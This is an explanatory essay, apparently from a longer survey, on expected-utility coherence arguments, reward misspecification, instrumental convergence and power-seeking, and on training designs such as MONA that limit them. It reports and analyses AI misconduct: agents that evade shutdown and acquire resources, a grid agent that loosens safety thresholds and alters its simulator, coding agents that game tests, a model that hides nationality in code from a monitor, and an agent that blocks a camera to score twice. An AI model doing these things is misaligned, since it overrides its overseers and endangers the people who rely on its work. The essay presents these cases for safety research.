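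Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump that relies on gaps. He also proves that following the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will meet, and it can predict its later choices. His defence therefore replaces one assumption about the agent's preferences with several about its memory and foresight. An agent with one small gap may also behave almost exactly like a maximiser, though one with many large gaps may not.

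The dispute over Completeness also affects the other conditions, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Bales wants a model that predicts what an AI does, and he suspects that the money pump for Completeness works for that purpose. Thornley asks instead whether the AI will really decide by maximising expected utility. Neither of them defends cyclic preferences. The example of the apple, banana and carrot gives an agent a good reason to avoid cycles, but an agent can avoid them and still lack a utility function.

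### Whether capable agents avoid every trap

Even a perfect money pump for every condition would not show that advanced AI will satisfy them all. According to the usual argument, developers will put enormous effort into making AI capable, and this effort will remove anything that makes it exploitable. Bales points out that successful organisations under heavy competitive pressure haven't removed such weaknesses. Suppose three directors vote on plans X, Y and Z:

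| Director | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Alice and Bob outvote Carol for X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice for Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob for Z over X. The board's preferences are therefore circular, even though each director's are consistent. Companies still decide by majority vote, presumably because this circularity rarely does them much harm in practice or because the benefits of majority voting outweigh the harm.

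Bales thinks the same may be true of AI. A cycle loses an agent money only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the goods to trade. People can also take advantage of an AI by feeding it false information or using their better knowledge of a market, and a perfectly consistent utility function doesn't protect it against either. Bales accepts that an agent's preferences can sometimes lead it into a bad series of choices without any trader, as the hospital administrator's might, but he thinks this calls for only limited protection.

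Complete protection also has drawbacks. Developers could instead spend the effort on making the system better at finance or at detecting lies. If the system describes the world in fine detail, it can't compute the choice with the highest expected utility in any reasonable time. And an AI with circular preferences might prefer not to build a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it could build a successor that prefers A to C. That successor would pay to exchange C for A, even though the original prefers C.

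Yudkowsky had already acknowledged that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but added that a powerful AI could still look consistent to us because we might be unable to find its remaining inconsistencies. This fits one of the weaker claims Bales considers, in which an AI comes close to maximising expected utility in the situations it meets most often, or in those where others are most likely to exploit it. The directors' voting cycle suggests that the pressure to be consistent is weak where exploitation is rare. It is weaker evidence about an AI that deals with thousands of people who are all looking for a weakness.

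### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The third premise, that maximising expected utility tells us something about behaviour, faces a different problem, because the agent that paid three cents for its own apple may have wanted to do exactly that. Bales notes that we can assign it utilities that rank a banana above an apple at time 1, a carrot above a banana at time 2, and an apple above a carrot at time 3. Its choices then contain no cycle, because an apple at time 1 and an apple at time 3 are different outcomes.

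We can do this for any behaviour at all. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, uses the point to argue that consistency alone doesn't make an agent pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Take any policy $\pi$ that names one action for each situation, and give every complete history $h$ the utility

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action the agent takes in } h \text{ follows } \pi, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

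An agent that follows $\pi$ has the maximum expected utility, 1. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) illustrates the argument with a creature that twitches on the ground and may be maximising the utility of making exactly those twitches. She also mentions a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted a trip to Paris, though the airline could describe the two payments as a money pump.

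Grace accepts that any behaviour is logically compatible with expected utility, but thinks Shah's argument misses what matters, because compatibility doesn't make all behaviours equally likely. Whether an agent is consistent also depends on its actual preferences, so an observer can't settle the question by inventing a utility function that fits its behaviour. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other wants to go out but can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we would expect the second to drive off once its couple agrees.

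In another of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week, upgrades it to \$7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays \$1 a week more than at the start and still can't go to morning classes. The program might value this exact series of purchases. But if it values a better membership and more money, and has weighed the two differently at each step, it has a reason to change. Its makers and users have the same reason to change it, and a competing program that avoided this mistake would have an advantage.

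Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent with a more consistent version of what it already wanted. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of 12 than to start wanting one particular sequence of purchases. It then wastes less and so pursues its aims more effectively. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this tendency is. People still make the inconsistent choices that Allais described, after hundreds of thousands of years in which such pressures could have affected them.

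Training can push systems more strongly toward consistent pursuit of outcomes. If developers score a program by the money it has at the end, a policy that trades in circles scores badly, and training will tend to remove it. We could still write down a utility function that the circular policy maximises, but the training process doesn't use that function. The push comes from the developers' decision to score results, so it gives us some reason to expect consistent pursuit of outcomes from systems trained this way, but not from every capable system. Bales similarly concludes, about the third premise, that to get predictions from expected utility we have to know something about which utility functions AI systems are likely to have, and that we might learn this by studying developers' current methods.

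### What separates outcomes from actions

If whole histories count as outcomes, a utility function can include a rule about actions, such as "never lie", though writing the rule correctly takes some care. Suppose the utility of a history is minus the number of lies the agent tells in it. The agent would then tell one lie today to avoid telling five next week, while a person who follows the rule would refuse.

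The designer could instead give a utility of 1 to histories in which the agent never lies and 0 to all others. The agent then won't tell a first lie to prevent later ones. But after a single lie, every history it can still reach has a utility of 0, so it has no further reason to be honest. To reproduce the rule in every situation, the designer can make each lie reduce utility by more than all later lies combined. For an agent that makes one statement a day, a lie could reduce utility by 1 on the first day, 1/3 on the second, 1/9 on the third and so on. Each penalty is twice the sum of all the penalties after it, so an agent with no other concerns never gains by lying now to avoid lying later.

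Whether an objective applies to outcomes or actions therefore depends partly on how we describe outcomes. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, the outcome of a coding agent's work is the series of observations that follow, including prompts, data and logs from testing and running the code. A reward for outcomes can penalise a particular command if the logs record the commands the agent used. Otherwise, the reward can depend only on the command's effects.

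A designer can sharpen the distinction by limiting what the utility function may refer to. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) considers agents that value only the state of the world at some final time. Some behaviour then fits no strict ranking. Suppose a robot can finish in the kitchen or the study wherever it starts. If it goes to the kitchen from the hall but to the study from the landing, no strict ranking of final rooms fits both choices. A ranking of whole histories could fit both, because it can count the route as part of the outcome.

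An agent that gives weight to its own acts still differs from one that gives weight only to their results. We can test for the difference by comparing two histories that leave the world in the same condition. In only one of them, the agent told a lie that nobody noticed and that changed nothing. An agent that values only results is indifferent between the two, while an agent that values honesty in itself prefers the history without the lie, whether its designer wrote that preference as a rule or as a utility function.

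The arguments from reach and adaptation support leaving the agent's acts out of its utility function. A designer can write "never lie" into the function without knowing much about the world, but to list the acts that would cure a particular patient, the designer would already have to know the cure. The argument from coherence favours neither agents that value outcomes nor agents that value actions, because an agent that consistently follows a rule also maximises some utility function.

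A designer can also make an agent value both outcomes and actions, but a large enough benefit can then outweigh a rule against an action. Suppose a medical assistant gives a cure a utility of 10 and a lie a utility of −3. It will lie whenever lying raises the chance of a cure by more than 30 percentage points. If the designer changes the penalty to −11, the assistant will not lie to cure one patient, but it will lie if that is certain to cure two who would otherwise die. To prevent this for any number of patients, the designer can cap the total value of cures below the penalty for a lie. The designer can instead put honesty strictly first, so that no benefit outweighs even a tiny risk of lying. The assistant then violates Continuity, but nobody has shown that this would expose it to a sure loss.

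## The risks of valuing outcomes, and designs that limit them

An agent that values only outcomes may use any means its search finds. If a designer makes a small mistake in describing the desired outcome, a capable agent can satisfy the description in a harmful way. Even a harmless goal can cause trouble, because almost any goal gives an agent some reason to keep running and gain resources.

### When a capable agent maximises the wrong reward

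In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues imagine an electricity company whose coding agent maintains the software for its grid. The agent earns reward for keeping outages low and for software that passes regular simulation tests. Most outages occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and the software shuts down part of the grid to protect it. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes increase its reward but also raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

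A less capable agent would be safer. If it acted at random, it would probably never write a change that the company accepted.

The company can forbid changes to the thresholds once it notices the problem. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually correct any single failure this way, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They support this with a theorem about how much a designer would have to tell the agent.

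In their model, each outcome $o$ has a true reward $r^*(o)$ between −1 and 1, which expresses what the designer wants. The designer gives the agent a proxy reward $\hat{r}$ before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues use two baselines to define a catastrophe:

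- The contemporary value $V_0$ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and lies there. It is useless but does little harm.
- The primordial value $\overline{V}$ is the expected true reward when a fully informed agent maximises a reward that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world to match an arbitrary pattern of numbers.

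They expect $\overline{V}$ to be near 0 and $V_0$ to be well above it. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

### How much the designer would have to specify

A simple case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and have a true reward of 1, while the rest have a true reward of 0. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent finds out which group it is, then brings about the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward.

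The designer doesn't know which group will matter. To reach an expected true reward of 0.5, the proxy must therefore put a safe outcome at the top of half the groups. A random ranking would do so in only 1% of them. The information needed to raise this share from 0.01 to 0.5 is at least

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}$$

per group, or about 2.33 million bits for all million groups.

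Theorem 1 generalises this calculation. If the agent's expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*;\hat{r}) \ge \frac{1}{p}\; d_{KL}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline{V}+\overline{\sigma}/2)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward. On the right, $p$ is the attainability of the easiest outcome, meaning the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. $\overline{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises an unrelated objective. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $d_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\text{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term $\overline{V}+\overline{\sigma}/2$ of 0.01, the divergence is again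 2.33 bits, and the total depends on $p$:

| Attainability of the easiest outcome | Minimum information | Size as a computer file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 233 bits | 29 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 2.33 million bits | 0.29 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 2.33 billion bits | 291 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.33 trillion bits | 291 gigabytes |

A file of 2.33 million bits takes up 0.29 megabytes, less than most photographs, but collecting that much information from human judgements would take a long time. When a person says which of two clips they prefer, the answer carries at most one bit. Someone who made one comparison every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 800 days to supply that many bits.

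The numbers could be much larger for real agents. Marklund and colleagues suggest that fully describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, the bound counts information from every source, so a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may already have many bits of information about what people want, even if most of that writing has nothing to do with energy grids.

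### Where the theorem's assumptions matter

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. Human preferences aren't independent in this way. For example, someone who would hate to find a vase broken on Monday would also hate to find it broken on Tuesday.

Theorem 2 allows for one kind of generalisation, in which outcomes fall into known categories. All outcomes in a category are equally good, and different categories are still independent. The bound stays the same except that $p$ becomes the attainability of the easiest category.

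Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much. If similar outcomes are always attainable or unattainable together, a category is no more likely to be attainable than any one of its members, and the designer still needs 2.33 million bits in our example. But if each category contains a million outcomes, and each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%. The bound then falls to 2.33 / 0.63 ≈ 3.7 bits.

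The second assumption seems closer to the truth for a broad category such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", since a grid operator can achieve this in many ways. A bound of 3.7 bits is too low to show that the task is hard, though it doesn't prove that 3.7 bits would be enough. Describing the category may be the hard part, because an agent has to know what counts as getting hurt in situations nobody has seen before. Theorem 2 assumes the categories' boundaries are known.

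The theorem also assumes that the designer's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable, but the two are connected. People want oxygen, for example, because they evolved on a planet that has plenty of it.

A third assumption is that the agent knows its environment exactly and maximises the proxy exactly. Developers often train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues note that such a system doesn't explicitly maximise any reward while people use it, but they leave open whether it might behave as if it were doing so.

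Finally, the designer specifies the proxy once and can't revise it, so the theorem doesn't cover an electricity company that watches its agent and corrects the reward as it goes.

### How bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic

The primordial baseline depends on what a highly capable agent with an arbitrary goal would do to the world, which is far from obvious. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call their earlier approach problematic for this reason and replace both baselines.

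The new upper reference point is the baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$, the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent, including whatever people would achieve by themselves. The lower reference point is the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$, the value of a course of events unrelated to the designer's preferences. Its formal definition uses the probability distribution over courses of events that has the shortest description as a computer program.

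The paper illustrates the definition with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build structures from blocks. If a program filled every position in the world with a random block, it would destroy a city that a player had spent years building, and the player would consider this a catastrophe. But the random blocks would almost certainly not form the city the player would hate most, such as one in which every building looks like a giant spider. The orthogonal value is therefore much better than what a malicious agent would produce. This fits the usual worry about AI, that a system will destroy what people value as a side effect.

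A result $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, between 0 and 1, if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

If a robot knocks over a vase, the result is slightly below $V^{\emptyset}$, so the degree is close to 0. If an agent undoes everything people have built, the result falls to $V^{\perp}$, and the degree is 1.

In a small grid example, Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0. About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the good state in which the agent finds the world, and 3.7 from improvements that people would make later. An agent that kept everything as it was and prevented all further improvement would produce a value of 4.1. This outcome is catastrophic to degree 3.7 / 7.8 ≈ 0.47, although nothing that existed would be lost. On this scale, lost progress and destruction count the same, so a designer who thinks destruction is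 worse would have to express that in the reward.

The shortest program also depends on the programming language. Marklund and colleagues expect all common languages to give similar results, but someone could invent a language in which the player's ideal city had the shortest description.

### Means that serve almost any goal

An agent can also be dangerous even when its goal sounds harmless. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2008) argues, for example, that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

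The robot can behave this way without valuing survival or money intrinsically. It can't win at chess after someone turns it off. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could spend money on chess books and tutors. Copies in different places would also make the loss of any one machine less serious.

Very different goals can require the same means. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an AI that calculates digits of pi, one that makes diamonds and one that keeps its reward button pressed. Factories would help all three, because they can produce computers, diamonds, or robots to guard the button.

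Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this instrumental convergence. He argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental values, because these would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations. Besides survival and resources, his examples include better technology, greater intelligence, and keeping one's present goals. An agent has reason to keep its goals because it judges any new goal by its current ones, as in Hibbard's proof.

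These reasons have exceptions. An agent that could hand its work to an identical copy might not care whether its own machine survived. A robot fetching coffee would sacrifice itself if that were the best way to get the coffee delivered, and it might do so more readily than a person because it has no survival instinct. An agent might also change its own goals. If others won't trade with it because they expect it to break its promises, it could gain by making promise-keeping one of its final goals and letting them verify the change.

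Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. Most people have a good instrumental reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

Resources are only worth acquiring if their benefits outweigh the drawbacks of acquiring them. In another of Bostrom's examples, an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that it counted correctly. Suppose it starts out 99% sure, and each check reduces its remaining doubt by a factor of ten. The first check raises its expected utility by 0.009 and the second by 0.0009. If checking doesn't reduce utility and the agent has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop, so even this modest goal can lead it to acquire resources without limit. If each check reduces utility by 0.001, the agent stops after one.

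An agent may also behave well only as a means to another goal. An agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi may help people as long as their cooperation gets it more computers. Bostrom warns that it would turn on them once it expected to calculate more digits without them.

### Counting outcomes with and without shutdown

Suppose an agent can let people shut it down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We don't know its utility function, so we treat the four utilities as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 75% chance that the agent must stay on to reach the best one. If staying on gave access to 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99%.

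We can reach the same result without random draws. Any four different utilities, such as 9, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest utility in six of these, so staying on is best in the other 18, or three quarters.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, develop this kind of argument for agents that act over many steps. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

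$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value of the best policy for a reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't affect the reward for the state it is already in, and it averages over many possible reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end such as shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in its current state or move to another and stay there, the current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

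Their theorems apply when an environment has a certain symmetry. For example, if going right offers a counterpart to everything the agent could do by going left, plus something more, then going right is optimal for more reward functions. Many environments in which people can shut an agent down have this structure. Turner and colleagues prove that in these environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Their original work showed that, in a small example, avoiding shutdown gives the best long-run average reward for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this bound to three quarters.

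All of these results count reward functions, but they don't show which ones designers or training processes will produce. A designer doesn't assign utilities to outcomes at random, so the right share for a real agent could be much higher or lower than three quarters. Two changes to our example show how much this matters.

Suppose first that the agent cares only about whether a certain lamp is on, and that the lamp is in the same state in all three outcomes that require the agent to stay on. Those outcomes then have the same utility, so they count as one draw, and staying on is best for the agent only half the time. Having more outcomes to choose from helps an agent only if it cares about the differences between them.

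If the four utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, staying on is best in 75% of cases. If the designer then adds 0.5 to the utility of shutdown, that share falls to about 27%. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of power depends on the distribution of rewards. If only shutdown is rewarded, shutdown is the state with the most power.

Someone who worries about power-seeking can reply that the designer has to get this bonus right, and that training may not produce the intended utilities even then. If an agent never faces shutdown during training, many goals fit its training equally well but may lead to different choices about shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Krakovna and Kramar (2023) used this idea to argue that an agent that learns its goal this way is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

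But the counting argument holds only if the agent pursues its learned goal over the long run. *The Veto Variable* also notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't generally optimise reward, so theorems about optimal policies may not apply to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats power-seeking as conditional on an agent's design and constraints. The argument therefore gives designers a reason to check how an agent treats shutdown, but not an estimate of how likely the agent is to resist.

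### Staying close to a base policy

A designer can limit either kind of harm by limiting how hard an agent optimises. One method starts from a base policy, such as the behaviour of a language model before reinforcement learning, and penalises the agent for moving away from it. If $P_0$ gives the base probability of each policy and $\hat{f}(\pi)$ is the expected proxy reward of policy $\pi$, the agent chooses with probability

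$$P_\lambda(\pi) = \frac{P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat{f}(\pi)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. At 0 the agent behaves like the base, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a pure maximiser.

Suppose an agent has three policies. The first is useless, with a base probability of 0.499 and proxy and true rewards of 0. The second is useful, with a base probability of 0.5 and proxy and true rewards of 1. The third exploits a flaw in the proxy, with a base probability of 0.001, a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −10.

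| Pressure $\lambda$ | Chance of the useful policy | Chance of the exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 72% | 1.1% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 80% | 8.8% | −0.07 |
| 5 | 2% | 97.8% | −9.75 |

A little pressure helps because it makes the useful policy more common while the exploit is still rare. More pressure makes the exploit dominate.

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, Goldilocks' Law (Theorem 3), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Some proxy and level of pressure give a higher expected true reward than the contemporary value $V_0$, however few bits the designer supplies. The theorem requires only that there are finitely many policies and outcomes and that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others.

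A designer can't determine from the theorem how much pressure to use. Its proof also relies on a proxy specially constructed by scaling down the true reward and adding random noise unrelated to it. Real proxies may have worse errors. If the exploit in our example had a true reward of −1,000, even the slightest pressure would lower the expected true reward.

Developers already use this method when they train language models with reinforcement learning but keep them close to the original model. They can also stop training early, which limits how much the agent learns about its environment. Both methods reduce the benefits of a capable agent along with the risks. For example, if the original model would almost never find a cure for cancer, a lightly optimized version is still unlikely to find one.

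### Learning preferences during operation

A designer can let the agent keep learning what people want instead of specifying everything in advance. The agent can learn from feedback people give as they watch it act, from asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and from observing its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues suggest this as a direction for research but don't prove that it prevents catastrophe.

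In the example with a million groups of outcomes, the designer needed 2.33 million bits because nobody knew which group would be attainable. An agent that waits until it knows which group is attainable can ask about outcomes from that group alone. Since 1% of outcomes are safe, it would propose about 100 on average before the designer approved one.

Uncertainty about preferences can also give an agent a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of giving its owner a utility of 10 and a 40% chance of giving her −20. Carrying out the plan without letting her intervene has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If she knows whether the plan is good and will switch the robot off if it is bad, for a utility of 0, leaving her in control has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. But a robot that was certain the plan was good would expect to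 gain nothing by leaving her in control, even if it was wrong.

This approach takes people's time, and it fails if they can't judge what the agent proposes. Feedback may also come too late, since the electricity company can't undo a blackout by correcting the reward afterwards. An agent that treats its owner's answers as the definition of what she wants can gain by asking leading questions, as the robot with the half-finished jigsaw did.

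### Judging actions by approval

A designer can also score each action by whether an overseer approves of it. The overseer could then reject the change to the grid's safety thresholds before it took effect, without waiting to see whether it reduced outages.

This may not be enough if the agent maximises the total approval it will receive, because it then has reason to secure future approval as an outcome. Suppose the overseer gives a score of 1 for each good action and wants to shut the agent down now. If the agent cooperates, it earns 1 for this step and nothing afterwards. If it evades shutdown, it earns 0 for this step but can earn 1 for each of the next nine, for a total of 9. The agent will therefore evade shutdown if it maximises its total score, but cooperate if it considers only the score for the present step.

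The designer could penalise evasion by 20 points, which would make cooperation better even for the first agent. But that works only if the overseer notices the evasion. An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't gain from evading even if nobody notices, provided evasion earns less approval at that step than cooperation. Similarly, Turner and colleagues find that in their simplest example, an agent that cares only about its next reward has no tendency to choose the side with more options if rewards are independent and identically distributed.

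### Looking one step ahead with approval for the long run

An agent that looks only one step ahead would normally be bad at long tasks. It would never buy yeast in the morning to have bread in the evening. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that deals with this by having the overseer think about the future instead. At each step $i$, training favours the action with the highest value of

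$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead add the rewards that actually follow.

If the overseer estimated future value perfectly, this agent would choose the same actions as one that planned ahead. The method is meant for cases where the reward is flawed and the overseer can't recognise every harmful plan. An agent trained on later rewards can learn a plan whose steps look harmless individually but together produce a high score. Under MONA, a preparatory step in such a plan earns nothing extra unless the overseer thinks it is useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its current state, immediate reward and approval, but not later states or rewards.

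They tested the method in three environments:

- In a coding task, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received reward for correct tests and then for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. If the task were to recognise prime numbers, for example, it could test only primes and then write a program that always answered "yes". It earned high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned less reward during training and did much better on the separate tests.
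- In a loan task, a language model rewrote an application and then decided whether to accept it. The applicant's nationality helped to predict how the loan would turn out, but a monitor checked the model's notes for references to it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in a code and use it in its decision. With MONA, it did not.
- In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to deliver one block. Ordinary training taught it to block a camera first so that it could score twice, while MONA taught it to deliver one block.

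Suppose each delivery in the grid world earns 1 and blocking the camera earns 0. An ordinary agent compares a total of 2 for the trick with 1 for honest work. A MONA agent deciding whether to block the camera considers only the immediate reward of 0 and the overseer's approval. If the overseer sees no use in blocking the camera, the agent has no reason to do it. But if the overseer based approval on the reward that followed, blocking the camera would earn approval for the second delivery. Farquhar and colleagues found that such tricks could return when approval depended on outcomes. They also found that better foresight by the overseer improved the results, and that even noisy foresight could work well.

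The experiments support the basic mechanism, but Farquhar and colleagues built the environments to demonstrate it. The two tasks with language models used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, and had only two steps each, so they don't show how well an overseer could guide an agent through hundreds of steps.

Even with MONA, an agent can earn undeserved approval with a single action, for instance by telling a person what they want to hear. It can also make a bad plan sound good to the overseer. MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would provide, so an agent that already acquired a long-term goal from other training might still pursue it.

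Its main drawback, shared by all scoring by approval, is that the overseer has to understand a plan to reward it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Training a program on their initial approval would not have rewarded that move. In Go this would only have made the program weaker, because the rules define winning exactly. On an energy grid with a flawed reward, a plan that no engineer understands might be just as brilliant, or it might be another way to reduce only the number of recorded outages. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend studying the method for far more capable systems, but in 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of that time, whose risks they considered too limited to justify the drawback.

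## What experiments show about language-model agents

The researchers who trained agents to open chests or reach coins knew the reward, so they could compare it with what the agents did. Language models are harder to assess this way. Developers train them to predict text and then to produce answers that people or checking programs score highly. This training produces billions of numbers, none of them labelled as a utility. To find out whether a model values something as an end, as a means, or not at all, researchers have to study its answers, actions, internal activity, or how these change during training.

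### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, to choose between short descriptions of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the two options because some models favour one letter. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they concentrated on those that earlier answers had left unclear.

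A model doesn't always answer the same question the same way. The researchers therefore gave each outcome $x$ a utility that varies from one answer to the next, with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$. If $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution, the model chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right).$$

If a kayak has a mean utility of 1, a horse has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model chooses the kayak about 84% of the time.

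The fitted utilities predicted new choices better in models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if the model chose at random between each pair.

Avoiding cycles is weak evidence that a model values anything, since someone who always chose the option that came first in the alphabet would avoid them too. But that rule would do badly on another test, which compared the utility a model gave to a lottery with the expected utility of its outcomes. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for example when it valued a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election and victories by individual candidates.

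Mazeika and colleagues also estimated utilities from the models' internal activity, using simple formulas called linear probes. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the models' answers.

### Whether the utilities treat means as means

To test for instrumental value, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small processes, each with two starting states and two end states. They checked whether some reward for the end states would produce a value function that matched the model's utilities for all four states.

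Suppose that working hard leads to a promotion 70% of the time and coasting does 20% of the time. A model gives the four states the utilities in the second column below. For simplicity, we treat its utilities for the end states as the rewards and calculate what the starting states should be worth, first with these probabilities and then with them swapped.

| State | Model's utility | Value with realistic probabilities | Value with swapped probabilities |
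|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No promotion | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Working hard | 1.0 | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 | 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 |
| Coasting | −0.5 | 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 |

This model's utilities fit the realistic process closely and the swapped one badly. The researchers likewise found that the fit improved with model capability when the probabilities were realistic but was poor when they were not, for example when hard work made promotion less likely. They conclude that models value some states as means to an end.

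The poor fit under unrealistic probabilities shows that the method doesn't find instrumental value everywhere, but it doesn't show that the models calculated anything. The results are also compatible with cached values, because a model that had learned from its training text to value hard work, without considering its effect on promotion, would fit the realistic process and fail to fit the swapped one. A model that recalculated would value hard work less once it learned that hard work reduced its chances of promotion, so its utilities would fit the swapped process as well as the realistic one.

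The models also discount delayed rewards differently from a standard value function, which uses a constant discount factor. Mazeika and colleagues offered models \$1,000 now or some other sum in 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices much better than a constant discount rate did. For example, suppose an agent multiplies the value of a sum by $1/(1+0.1n)$ when the sum is $n$ months away. It values \$1,080 next month at about \$982, so it takes \$1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, it values the \$1,000 and the \$1,080 at about \$455 and \$470 respectively, so it prefers to wait the extra month. A constant discount factor can't produce both choices.

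The researchers also compared the models' utilities with how much power each outcome would give an AI. The utilities rose moderately with non-coercive power, while more capable models tended to give low utility to coercive power. More capable models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. We would expect this from an agent that wants to keep its goals so that it can achieve them. But a model could also dislike such futures in themselves, or have learned from human writing that people dislike them, and we can't tell which explanation is right from a single utility for each outcome.

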